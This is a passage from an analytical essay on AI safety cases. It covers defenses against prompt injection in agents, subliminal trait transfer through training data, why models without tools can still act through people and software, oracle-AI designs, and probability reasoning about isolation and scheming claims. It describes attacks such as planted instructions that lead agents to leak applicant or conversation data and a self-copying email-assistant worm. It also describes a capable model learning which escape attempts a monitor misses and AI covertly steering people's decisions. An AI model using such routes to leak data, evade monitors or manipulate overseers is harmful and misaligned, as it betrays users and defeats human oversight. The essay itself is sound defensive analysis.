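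SPA, by Girrens and Wang, extends the protection to agents with memory. An agent might store an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. A careless design would then give the planner the invoice as part of its own memory. SPA gives the planner a description of the stored item but withholds the contents and their label. It also checks the whole plan before running any of it.

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori on an interpreter with computer-checked proofs that its tracking has no leaks of the kind they found in CaMeL. The proofs assume that developers label data sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools. They also allow a deliberate exception, in which the planner declares before seeing any data that it will trust a particular value, such as the payment details in a file the user told it to use.

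| System and test | Completed with checks off | Completed with checks on | Successful attacks with checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, banking tasks, GPT-5.2 (rerun by Garby and colleagues) | 67% | 38% | None in the runs that finished |
| FIDES, banking tasks, GPT-4o | 65% | 53% | None, after corrections to the scoring |
| SPA, all AgentDojo tasks | 53% | 29% | None |
| Randori, banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | Checks always on | 75% | 2 of 432 |

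The rows use different models, policies and attacks, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. But turning the checks on reduced the number of completed tasks in every system that could run without them. Randori's two failures both came from a task in which the user asks the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a file, and the planner had declared that it would trust the file. When Garby and colleagues removed the planner's power to make exceptions, the attack failed, but some legitimate tasks failed too. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 of 48.

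Some designers accept this limit openly. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper by researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, proposes several designs for LLM agents that "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Without such a restriction, an agent that could follow any instruction in a document would also follow those written by an attacker.

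Connecting several protected agents can let untrusted text reach a planner again. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave three agents a joint task and ran CaMeL on each. A coordinating agent got information about job applicants from a database agent, had its reader summarize it, and asked a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague. The first two agents correctly treated the database text as untrusted. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treats every request as trusted. Text that an attacker had planted in the database therefore reached that planner, and the messaging agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

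The team proved that, under mild assumptions, any such group of agents has this flaw if even one tool returns untrusted data. Its repair resembles a parameterized query. The coordinator must send its instruction and the data separately, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that contains data from a tool. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time with no protection, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the repair. There were 949 attacked runs for each model, so the true success rate of these attacks against the repaired system could still be as high as about 0.4 percent for any one model. The argument that the repaired system cannot take an unplanned step therefore rests mainly on its design.

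### Number lists that passed on a preference

All these systems protect a model already in use. Text can also influence a model during training, and a 2025 experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that this can happen even when the text contains nothing a person would recognize as an instruction. They called the effect subliminal learning. The study appeared in the journal Nature on April 15, 2026, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*.

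In the experiment, researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by telling it that it loves owls, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. They then train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without telling it about owls, and ask it to name its favorite animal.

Nature Asia reports that the student named the teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for a student whose teacher had no favorite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. In another version, the teacher was misaligned and the researchers also removed numbers with negative associations, but the student still produced harmful answers.

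The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and the student were the same underlying model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical explanation, simplified here. Suppose both models start with the same parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behavior, and a little extra training changes the teacher's parameters by t. The teacher's answers to the number prompts then change by roughly Jt, where the matrix J describes how those answers respond to each parameter. The student takes one small training step toward the teacher's answers. With squared error and a step size of η, this step changes the student's parameters by s = ηJᵀJt.

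The overlap between the teacher's change t and the student's change s is t·s = η‖Jt‖², which cannot be negative. It is positive whenever the teacher's trait has affected its number lists, even slightly. The student then moves partly in the teacher's direction, which may include a fondness for owls. If the student starts from different parameters, its J is different and the overlap can be zero or negative. The argument covers only one small step, so it gives no estimate of how strong the effect will be after full training.

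Later work found the effect fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied small open models trained with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when the team trained all the parameters. It also depended on the opening instructions. In one test, a student chose the wolf 9 percent of the time before training. After training, it chose the wolf about 50 percent of the time when it saw the same opening instructions as in training, and 13 percent when it saw none. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* also calls the transfer fragile and not yet explained.

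OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether the same limits apply to OpenAI's models, on which the original study found the effect most reliably. Developers therefore have little reason to expect every trait to spread through filtered data, but they also cannot claim that removing every mention of a trait makes it unable to spread.

Given the condition about shared base models, recording which model generated each part of a training set is probably a better precaution than reading the data more carefully. A developer can then refuse to train a new model on the output of a misaligned model with the same base. Like CaMeL's interpreter, this check depends on where the data came from, so it can work even when nobody can see anything wrong with the data.

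## Models said to have no tools

CaMeL's reader has no tools, so an attacker who fools it can corrupt its text but cannot make it send anything. A developer might make the broader claim that a whole chatbot without tools can only write text and therefore cannot cause harm. It may well be true that such a chatbot can only write text. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's first tools in 2023, it wrote that "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text". It added, in the same passage quoted by the trade site CMSWire, that following any instructions in the text takes "another process".

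The second half does not follow, because developers build models so that someone or something will use the text. The other process may be a person who takes the model's advice, a program that displays or runs its output, another model that reads it, or a training run that uses it as data. Removing the model's tools does not limit what any of these can do.

The claim that a model has no tools is nearly worthless if the person reading its output wants to do harm. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a poison doesn't need the chatbot to have tools. OpenAI's 2025 framework sensibly applies its "System Architecture" claim only to the risk from a misaligned model, not to the risk from malicious users. The claim merits closer examination when the people and programs that receive the text mean no harm.

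### People who act on the text

In 2025, doctors at the University of Washington described a man who had consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet. He replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months and was hospitalized with bromide poisoning. The doctors never saw his conversation, but when they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The model needed no tools, since the man bought and ate the bromide himself, and it needed no particular skill at persuasion.

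Advice can change what people do without changing much of what they believe. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly assigned some of them to talk with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their own finances. The assistant generally recommended spending less. Its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but did little to change their understanding of economics.

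A misaligned model might also try to get people to do things they had not asked about, and then it would have to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models can do this. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, AI moved agreement by about 13 points. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the issues, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

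The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked with an AI or with one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The participants gave the money themselves, but they would have kept much of it without the model's text.

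These effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. That is reassuring about elections, but less so about a model that only has to persuade one person to act once, because the charity still kept the first donation after the effect faded.

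Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

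The three researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) goes further and argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not carried over to the real world at all. Both arguments are mostly about voters, who have little reason to bring up a given policy with a chatbot. But a model inside an AI company might talk with the same few engineers every day about the same technical decisions, including any it was trying to influence.

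*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a small trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference analyzed data with an AI agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. At each step, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favor, and the specialists did not know this. They went along with the agent's choice on 86 percent of the analytical decisions, where chance would give 50 percent. When they later had to justify their choices, only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. The agent could write and run code, so the trial did not test a tool-less model. It also does not show that experts would accept a harmful suggestion, because both options were always reasonable. But it suggests that leaving the decision to a human is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, at least for judgment calls with no clearly right answer.

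### Software that displays or runs the text

Some applications act on a model's text without a person's approval. Many chat programs load any image whose address appears in an answer, and the EchoLeak attack used this behavior to extract data from Microsoft's assistant.

ChatGPT had the same problem in 2023, with no tools involved. In a demonstration, a malicious website added hidden instructions to any text that a visitor copied from it. If the visitor pasted the text into ChatGPT, the model ended its answer with a tiny image whose address contained details from the conversation. The visitor's browser sent those details to the attacker when it loaded the image. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, a guide from the software security nonprofit OWASP, lists the demonstration among its references.

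Applications that run generated code give the model much more access. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building language model applications, had a feature that answered math questions by asking the model to write a short Python program and running it. In 2023, researchers pointed out that a user could word a question so that the model wrote a program to do something else, such as read the passwords stored on the machine. The model only wrote text, but LangChain ran that text with all of the application's access. The developers switched to a library meant to evaluate only arithmetic. Later that year, someone reported that a crafted expression could run arbitrary code through the new library as well.

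OWASP compares unsafe output handling to giving users indirect access to extra functions, since a user's prompt can control what the model writes. It advises developers to treat the model like any other user and check its output before passing it on. For example, an application can show a link as plain text instead of loading it. This is a good structural fix because it works whatever the model writes. But the model's developer often doesn't write the application, and can't promise that whoever does will handle the output safely.

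### Other models and training archives

A model without tools can still act through the tools of any agent that reads its output. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a model with no tools wrote a summary that led another agent to email job applicants' details to an outsider.

The text can also spread from one assistant to another. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built a worm for email assistants in a laboratory setup. The malicious email contained a prompt that made the assistant's model copy the prompt into its reply, along with personal data from the user's mailbox. When the reply arrived, the recipient's assistant stored it for later reference. The next time that assistant drafted an answer, its model read the prompt and copied it again. Each model only wrote replies, and the email software sent them automatically, as the users had allowed.

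Training is slower but harder to trace. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes referred to details from a fictional scenario, including an invented chicken company. The details came from an earlier experiment on how a Claude model that could only write text reasoned about its own training. The older model had no way to reach its successor directly, but researchers published the transcripts, a program collected some of them as training data, and training adjusted the new model to fit them. Anthropic noticed because the details were so odd. A preference passed on through lists of numbers, as in the subliminal learning experiments, would have been much harder to notice.

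A developer can keep its own transcripts out of its training data, but others may still collect the text. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) studied comments that undisclosed AI agents had posted on Reddit during a field experiment that was later abandoned. An archive of those comments is now available, and a company that collects text from the web might include it without knowing where it came from.

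### The debate about oracle AI

Philosophers discussed most of this before capable chatbots existed. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined an "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions. They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke pointed out that even if a perfect box blocks every other route, an Oracle can still affect the world through its answers. They mention informal role-plays in which one person played the Oracle and tried to talk another into releasing it, with surprising success, though games between volunteers provide very little evidence about AI.

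Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two designs that should work even if the Oracle is far cleverer than its keepers and wants to escape. The first removes the incentive to manipulate readers. The operators switch the Oracle off as soon as it has answered. Usually they then read the answer, and the Oracle's reward is zero whatever it wrote. Occasionally, at random, nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true value and scores the answer against it. If F is the true value and o the Oracle's answer, the reward is

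R = I · S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if someone reads it, and S is a score that is highest on average when o is the Oracle's honest best estimate. A manipulative answer earns nothing, because the reward is zero whenever there is a reader to manipulate.

The drawback is that the Oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained an Oracle to predict the profits of fictional companies when those profits depended partly on its forecasts. Once a forecast was public, the company earned 70 percent of what it would have made otherwise, plus 60 percent of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 without a public forecast, the Oracle correctly learned to predict 6, and the company then made 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but an Oracle that searched for self-fulfilling forecasts would be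 setting the company's profits instead of predicting them.

The proof also assumes that this reward is the Oracle's only goal. Developers do not know how to verify this for a language model, so a safety case built on this design would still depend on a claim about the model's inclinations.

The second design limits how much the Oracle can say. At the extreme, it may answer only yes or no, and I find it hard to see how it could persuade anyone to release it with one word. A longer list of permitted answers is more useful but harder to vet. Splitting a long answer among several Oracles doesn't necessarily help. If two Oracles can each send any of 32 safe messages, there are 1,024 combinations, some of which may be dangerous.

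Hackenburg and colleagues have since tested a mild version of this limit, although their aim was to explain why AI is so persuasive. Their AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly. When they limited it to about 55 words and delayed each reply by about the time a human would take to type it, it made roughly 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it lost its advantage over the best human group. Ordinary software can easily enforce a cap on length and speed, and the cap works whatever the model is inclined to do. But the capped model was still about as persuasive as specially coached elite debaters, who shifted opinions by almost 10 points.

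### Tools that arrive later

Part of the old debate was about whether people would accept systems that only give advice. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* reports that in 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a "tool" AI, which shows its user options and leaves the user to act, "ought to be our default picture" of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that this was not obviously how developers would or should build it. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that advisory systems would be less capable than ones that act for themselves, so there would always be pressure to let them act.

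ChatGPT is a good test of Branwen's view, and it soon supported it. When it launched on November 30, 2022, it could only write text. On March 23, 2023, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced tools that let it look up current information, run computations and use other companies' services. According to the announcement, users had been asking for plugins since the launch. A safety case written in January 2023 that relied on the absence of tools would have been accurate at the time but out of date within three months.

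In that case, at least, the company that made the change would also have written the safety case. A week later an independent programmer released Auto-GPT, a short program that turned OpenAI's GPT-4 into an agent. OpenAI was selling access to a model that produced text. Auto-GPT sent the model a goal, carried out the commands in its replies and sent back the results. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can do the same, and the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. So "has no tools" can only describe a particular deployment, and a developer who sells access to the bare model should assume that customers will connect it to tools.

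### What the restriction is worth

Withholding tools is still worthwhile. Most obviously, it slows a model down. Without tools, the Anthropic model that scanned thousands of real targets would have had to persuade somebody to do the scanning or rely on an application to run its code. That person or program may also refuse, as the open-source maintainer in AISI's test did. And the model can't see whether its plan worked or correct a mistake unless someone reports back, a limitation Stuxnet's creators also faced after their malware had crossed the air gap.

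The restriction also leaves fewer routes to check. A networked sandbox can have indirect routes out, such as OpenAI's package service. If a model only writes text, a reviewer can trace that text to every person and system that receives it. Much of this is easy to test. The reviewer can have the model write a link to a server the reviewer controls and see whether a request arrives, or write a harmless command and see whether anything runs it. People are harder to test, but the developer can at least keep their number small, train them, and require a second person who has not talked to the model to approve any consequential step.

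A safety case could then defend something like the following, with the details changed to suit the system:

> If the separate isolation claim holds, this version of the model can affect anything outside its sandbox only through replies of at most 60 words, which our software shows as plain text to 40 named analysts. The software loads no links, runs no code, and passes no replies to other programs, other models or training data. The model can therefore cause harm outside the sandbox only if an analyst acts on a reply, which includes copying it to another system. We argue separately that this is unlikely. This claim does not cover an analyst who intends harm, and it expires if we change the model, the software, the list of analysts or what happens to stored replies.

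## How to put a probability on "cannot"

A reader of a claim like the one about the 40 analysts still has to decide how likely it is to be true. Treating "cannot" as a probability of zero ignores the chance that the argument behind it contains a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains how to include that chance. It discusses disasters such as a particle collider destroying the Earth, but the reasoning applies to any safety claim.

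### When the argument itself is wrong

An expert who puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion has really estimated how likely the disaster is if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability is

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound)

where the bar means "given that the argument is". An impossibility claim sets P(harm | sound) to zero and leaves the second half of the sum as it was.

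Suppose a developer calculates that a model has a one in a million chance of causing a serious harm from inside its sandbox during a year of tests. A reviewer thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the argument is unsound and, if it is, a 10 percent chance of the harm. The probability of harm is then

0.000001 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.02 ≈ 0.002

This is 0.2 percent, about 2,000 times the developer's figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, so improving the original calculation would hardly change it.

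| Change to the example | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.2001% |
| The developer refines "one in a million" to "one in a billion" | 0.2000% |
| The developer shows that the harm is impossible if the argument is sound | 0.2000% |
| Further checks halve the chance that the argument is unsound | 0.1001% |
| Another barrier, unaffected by the mistake, cuts the chance of harm in that case from 10% to 1% | 0.0201% |

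An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a separate estimate of how likely harm is if the argument is unsound. One safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, put the risk of a runaway conversion of the Earth into "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of containing an error. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed a flaw. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be around to observe an Earth that hadn't. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion held despite the flaw.

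Ord and colleagues divide the possible faults into theory, model and calculation. Their example of a bad model is a 1954 American nuclear test that produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had overlooked how one form of lithium would behave. The same division helps with isolation claims. A computer-checked proof nearly eliminates calculation errors, but KRACK exploited something missing from the model of the Wi-Fi handshake, and Meltdown exploited a mistaken general belief about what processors keep private.

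It is hard to say how often arguments are unsound. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received the scrutiny that leading ones get. Serious flaws must be more common than that, because many never lead to a retraction. Isolation claims at AI companies failed at least three times in 2026, which makes 2 percent look generous to the developer, but nobody has counted the claims that held.

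A reviewer can instead estimate the chance that each of the five conditions behind an impossibility claim is false. If that chance is 1 percent for each, the chance that at least one is false is between 1 percent (if they all fail together) and 5 percent (if no two can fail together). Estimating each condition separately also helps the reviewer decide what to check next. Someone who doubts the list of paths far more than the firewall should spend the remaining time on the list.

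A second argument can reduce the remaining doubt if it doesn't depend on the first. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider first argued that any black hole the machine made would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, a black hole would be dangerous only if it quickly lost its electric charge, which known physics suggests it could not do. If that was wrong too, natural collisions would have produced black holes that destroyed dense stars, but astronomers can still see those stars.

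### A safeguard that may be perfect

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two safeguards usually underestimates the chance that both will fail. Experiments have shown that programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If two such programs each fail once in 1,000 times, they will generally fail together more often than once in a million.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a special case in which multiplying probabilities is valid. One of them had helped assess the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody expected it to be free of faults, and the requirement was only that it fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and simple enough that its design might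 have no faults.

Let p₁ be the probability that the main system fails on a given demand, and p₂ the probability that the backup is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand it might someday face. If the backup is perfect, the reactor always shuts down. If it is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that it fails whenever the main system does. The reactor can then fail to shut down only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect, so

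P(both fail) ≤ p₁ × p₂

With p₁ at one in 1,000 and p₂ at one in 100, the limit is one in 100,000. Multiplying them is valid because imperfection is a fixed fact about the backup. Once p₁ and p₂ are known, a failure of the main system on a hard demand is no further evidence about whether the backup has a fault, though it would be strong evidence about whether an ordinary, imperfect backup was about to fail on the same demand.

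The result holds only if each safeguard can prevent the harm alone and the two share very little equipment. "Perfect" must mean that the safeguard never fails in the way that matters. A valid proof doesn't guarantee this, because its specification might be wrong. The figure for the main safeguard must come from the kinds of demand it will face.

This last condition is hard to meet with AI. Suppose a monitor misses one escape attempt in 50, and there is a 5 percent chance that the isolation behind it is imperfect. The limit is then one in 1,000 per attempt. But a capable model may work out which attempts the monitor misses and make only those. Then p₁ rises toward 1, and the only protection left is the 95 percent chance that the isolation is perfect.

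That 95 percent is still very useful because it does not fall with use. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that the chance that a program is perfect is a lower limit on its chance of never failing, however long it runs. A safeguard that fails once in 10,000 attempts has about an 86 percent chance of failing at least once in 20,000. A barrier with a 95 percent chance of being perfect has at least a 95 percent chance of surviving any number of attempts, provided nobody changes it.

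### Safeguards that fail together

Reviewers never know p₁ and p₂ exactly, and one doubt may affect both. For example, if the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs, both systems may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term, C, for the probability of a common cause that defeats both safeguards:

P(both fail) ≤ C + p₁ × p₂

Littlewood and Rushby suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value of C for a simple pair of systems like Sizewell's. With the earlier figures, this doubles the limit to two in 100,000. British assessors commonly won't accept a failure probability below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for any system, however good the evidence looks. Littlewood and Rushby interpret this practice as a judgment that some doubt about shared causes always remains.

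The common cause can easily be the largest part of the risk. Suppose an AI developer has a sandbox, a network filter and a monitor, each of which fails one time in 100. Multiplying these probabilities gives a one in a million chance that all three fail together. Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures happen because someone has stolen an administrator's password, which disables all three. The chance that all three fail together is then at least one in 200, which is 5,000 times higher. Adding a fourth safeguard under the same password would lower the multiplied figure to one in 100 million, but the actual risk would stay at about one in 200. Moving one of the safeguards to a different administrator would reduce the risk far more.

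The shared cause doesn't have to be technical. At Anthropic, a misunderstanding with a testing partner weakened both the isolation and the model's restraint.

### What failure-free tests can show

Developers often support a claim of safety by counting the tests in which nothing went wrong. If every test has the same probability p of a failure and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how large p could be before such a result becomes surprising, set this chance to 5 percent:

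(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 tests without a failure, the bound is about 1 percent, and a bound of one in a million would take 3 million tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider such testing practical for failure rates down to about one in 10,000, which requires 30,000 tests by this rule.

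They also require that test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real use and that whatever judges the results can recognize a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, warn that "passed N tests" could be true of almost any system if nobody counts the failures in between. The rule needs n consecutive tests without a failure, with no other tests omitted.

Independence is harder to achieve. Zhao and colleagues count a whole episode, from a reactor's departure from safe operation to its shutdown, as one demand. They can reasonably treat two episodes months apart as independent, but not two cycles of the same control loop. Likewise, 500 commands that an AI agent types during one attempt to leave a sandbox count as one trial. If agents leave notes for one another, as OpenAI's did, even separate attempts may not be independent.

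Repeated runs in one environment have a similar problem. Suppose a developer builds ten sandboxes and runs a model 300 times in each without an escape. Treating these as 3,000 trials gives an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the escape rate. But if the main worry is that someone configured a sandbox wrongly, the developer has sampled only ten configurations. Even if the tests would have revealed every error, up to 26 percent of sandboxes built in the same way could be faulty. (This uses the full formula, because 3/n is a rough approximation for so few trials.) The same caution applies to Anthropic's 141,006 runs.

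Tests by a weaker attacker do not count toward n. If last year's model fails to escape in 3,000 attempts, the rule of three gives an upper bound on that model's escape rate, but not on this year's model's. Likewise, tests with a fixed list of old prompt injections give no upper bound on the success rate of an attacker who writes new ones.

Failure-free tests also cannot easily show that a barrier is perfect, because a program with a tiny failure rate would produce nearly the same results as a perfect one. Zhao and colleagues found that, under the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with an assessor's limited beliefs, confidence in perfection might not increase even after infinitely many successful tests. They suggest aiming for "quasi-perfection", a failure rate so low that the system will probably never fail during its life. If a reactor needs its shutdown system twice a year for 50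 years, a failure rate of one in 10,000 uses gives about a 99 percent chance of no failure.

That works for a reactor because its emergencies aren't chosen to trigger the fault. An attacker searches for the one input in a billion that opens the sandbox and, once it finds it, can use it every time. A very low failure rate on random inputs is therefore a poor substitute for perfection against a capable model.

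### Confidence in a whole safety case

A safety case usually contains many claims, and a reviewer needs some way to combine the doubts about them. Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 partly for this purpose. Its central rule is that no credible doubt may remain that would change the conclusion. Some minor doubts can stay, but the people responsible must examine and consciously accept them. A reviewer applies this rule before calculating anything, so a high score for the rest of the case cannot compensate for an unanswered doubt that would overturn it.

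Assurance 2.0 also asks whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe compares the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, a, with its probability if the claim is false, b:

(a − b) / (a + b)

A score near 1 means strong evidence, and a score near 0 means the evidence hardly distinguishes the two cases. Suppose a red team finds no way out of a sandbox. If the sandbox is sealed, this result is certain, so a = 1. A weak team might find nothing 80 percent of the time even if a route exists, which gives a score of about 0.11. If a strong team would miss a route only 10 percent of the time, the score is about 0.82.

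Both teams would report that they found no route, but the two reports would change a reviewer's estimate by different amounts. If the reviewer began with a 10 percent probability that the sandbox was not sealed, the weak team's failure would reduce it only to about 8 percent, while the strong team's would reduce it to about 1 percent.

Once the individual claims have probabilities, a reviewer can multiply them if they are independent and all have to be true. If they may not be independent, the reviewer can add up the doubts, which gives a cautious upper limit on the total doubt. Both methods require very high confidence in each claim to reach high confidence in the whole argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies them to a seven-part fragment of an argument that a model could not help hackers much. Being 95 percent confident in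 the fragment required 99.3 percent confidence in each part. With 95 percent confidence in each part, confidence in the fragment would have been only about 70 percent.

One study obtained probabilities from a panel of language models using a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates and then revise them after reading one another's reasoning. This improves on one engineer's unexplained guess because other people can repeat the procedure and read the reasons. But repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and models trained on similar text may well share blind spots.

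Barrett and colleagues also distinguish the strength of a claim from confidence in it. A forecaster who predicts a sunny day may be right 19 times out of 20. Similarly, a developer can claim either that a leak is impossible, with 90 percent confidence, or that a leak has less than a one in 1,000 chance, with 99 percent confidence. The weaker claim may be more useful to a decision-maker because less of the risk lies in doubt about the argument.

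Whichever claim the developer makes, someone has to track the doubts about it, or "defeaters". Drawing on a survey of 46 papers, *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each one. The record covers who found the defeater and in which version of the system, whether the team has resolved it, what risk remains after any fix, and what should prompt another review. For an isolation claim, a new model or network service would be an obvious prompt.

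### Reviews of Google DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers do not share. The case concerns the model's ability rather than its surroundings, but it is one of the few public examples on which outsiders have tried these methods. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

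*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that took six reviewers about four person-months. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and for listing some of its defeaters. But DeepMind had neither quantified the risks those defeaters left nor explained why they were acceptable. Under the rule in Assurance 2.0, the reviewers therefore could not accept the remaining risks or move on to assessing confidence in the whole case.

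The reviewers also challenged the claim that severe harm requires stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither incident involved an AI, but both suggest that one accepted change can do enormous damage under ordinary oversight, even when nobody is hiding anything.

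The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on those tasks, and only weak support to the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. The stealth tests were also not fully independent of one another, so counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence. The reviewers considered calculating numerical scores but did not report any in their main findings, because they thought the inputs were too subjective and because better arithmetic would not settle the main disagreement, which was about whether the tests measured the right thing.

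In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to use DeepMind's case as part of another safety case. They invented a company, RobotCorp, that wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work beside people. They found DeepMind's case unsound for this purpose because it had unresolved defeaters. It also relied on oversight inside Google, which a customer does not get with the model.

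The draft safety case for RobotCorp, an invented company, claims that scheming by the agent has less than a one in 40,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm. This is not DeepMind's estimate. Barrett and colleagues began with a target of one in 10,000 for all harm over three months. They allotted half to harm involving human malice and divided the other half equally between mistakes and scheming. One in 40,000 is therefore the limit set for scheming, and the draft contains no evidence that the real risk is that low. They write that the figure still needs justification, and they list the lack of any derivation for the original one in 10,000 as an open defeater.

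Another gap in the division is that it leaves nothing for harm the agent could cause by acting directly on the company's systems. The draft assigns the whole one in 40,000 to harm through the code the agent writes for the robots. The authors say they had not yet set the shares.

Under the argument-failure formula, if an unsound argument would mean a 10 percent chance of unacceptable harm, RobotCorp could meet its target only if the chance that its argument was unsound was less than one in 4,000. A case with 95 percent confidence leaves a one in 20 chance that the argument is unsound. RobotCorp could make up some of the difference with physical limits on the robots that no code can override, since these would reduce the harm even if the argument about the agent was wrong.

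RobotCorp also plans to check the agent's code with several different tools. Barrett and colleagues warn that these tools will catch no more than one would if they all miss the same flaws, which is likely if the agent helped write the tools. By the end of the exercise, the imaginary company was deciding only whether to pay for more controls and evidence, and no longer whether to deploy the agent.

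### The objection of false precision

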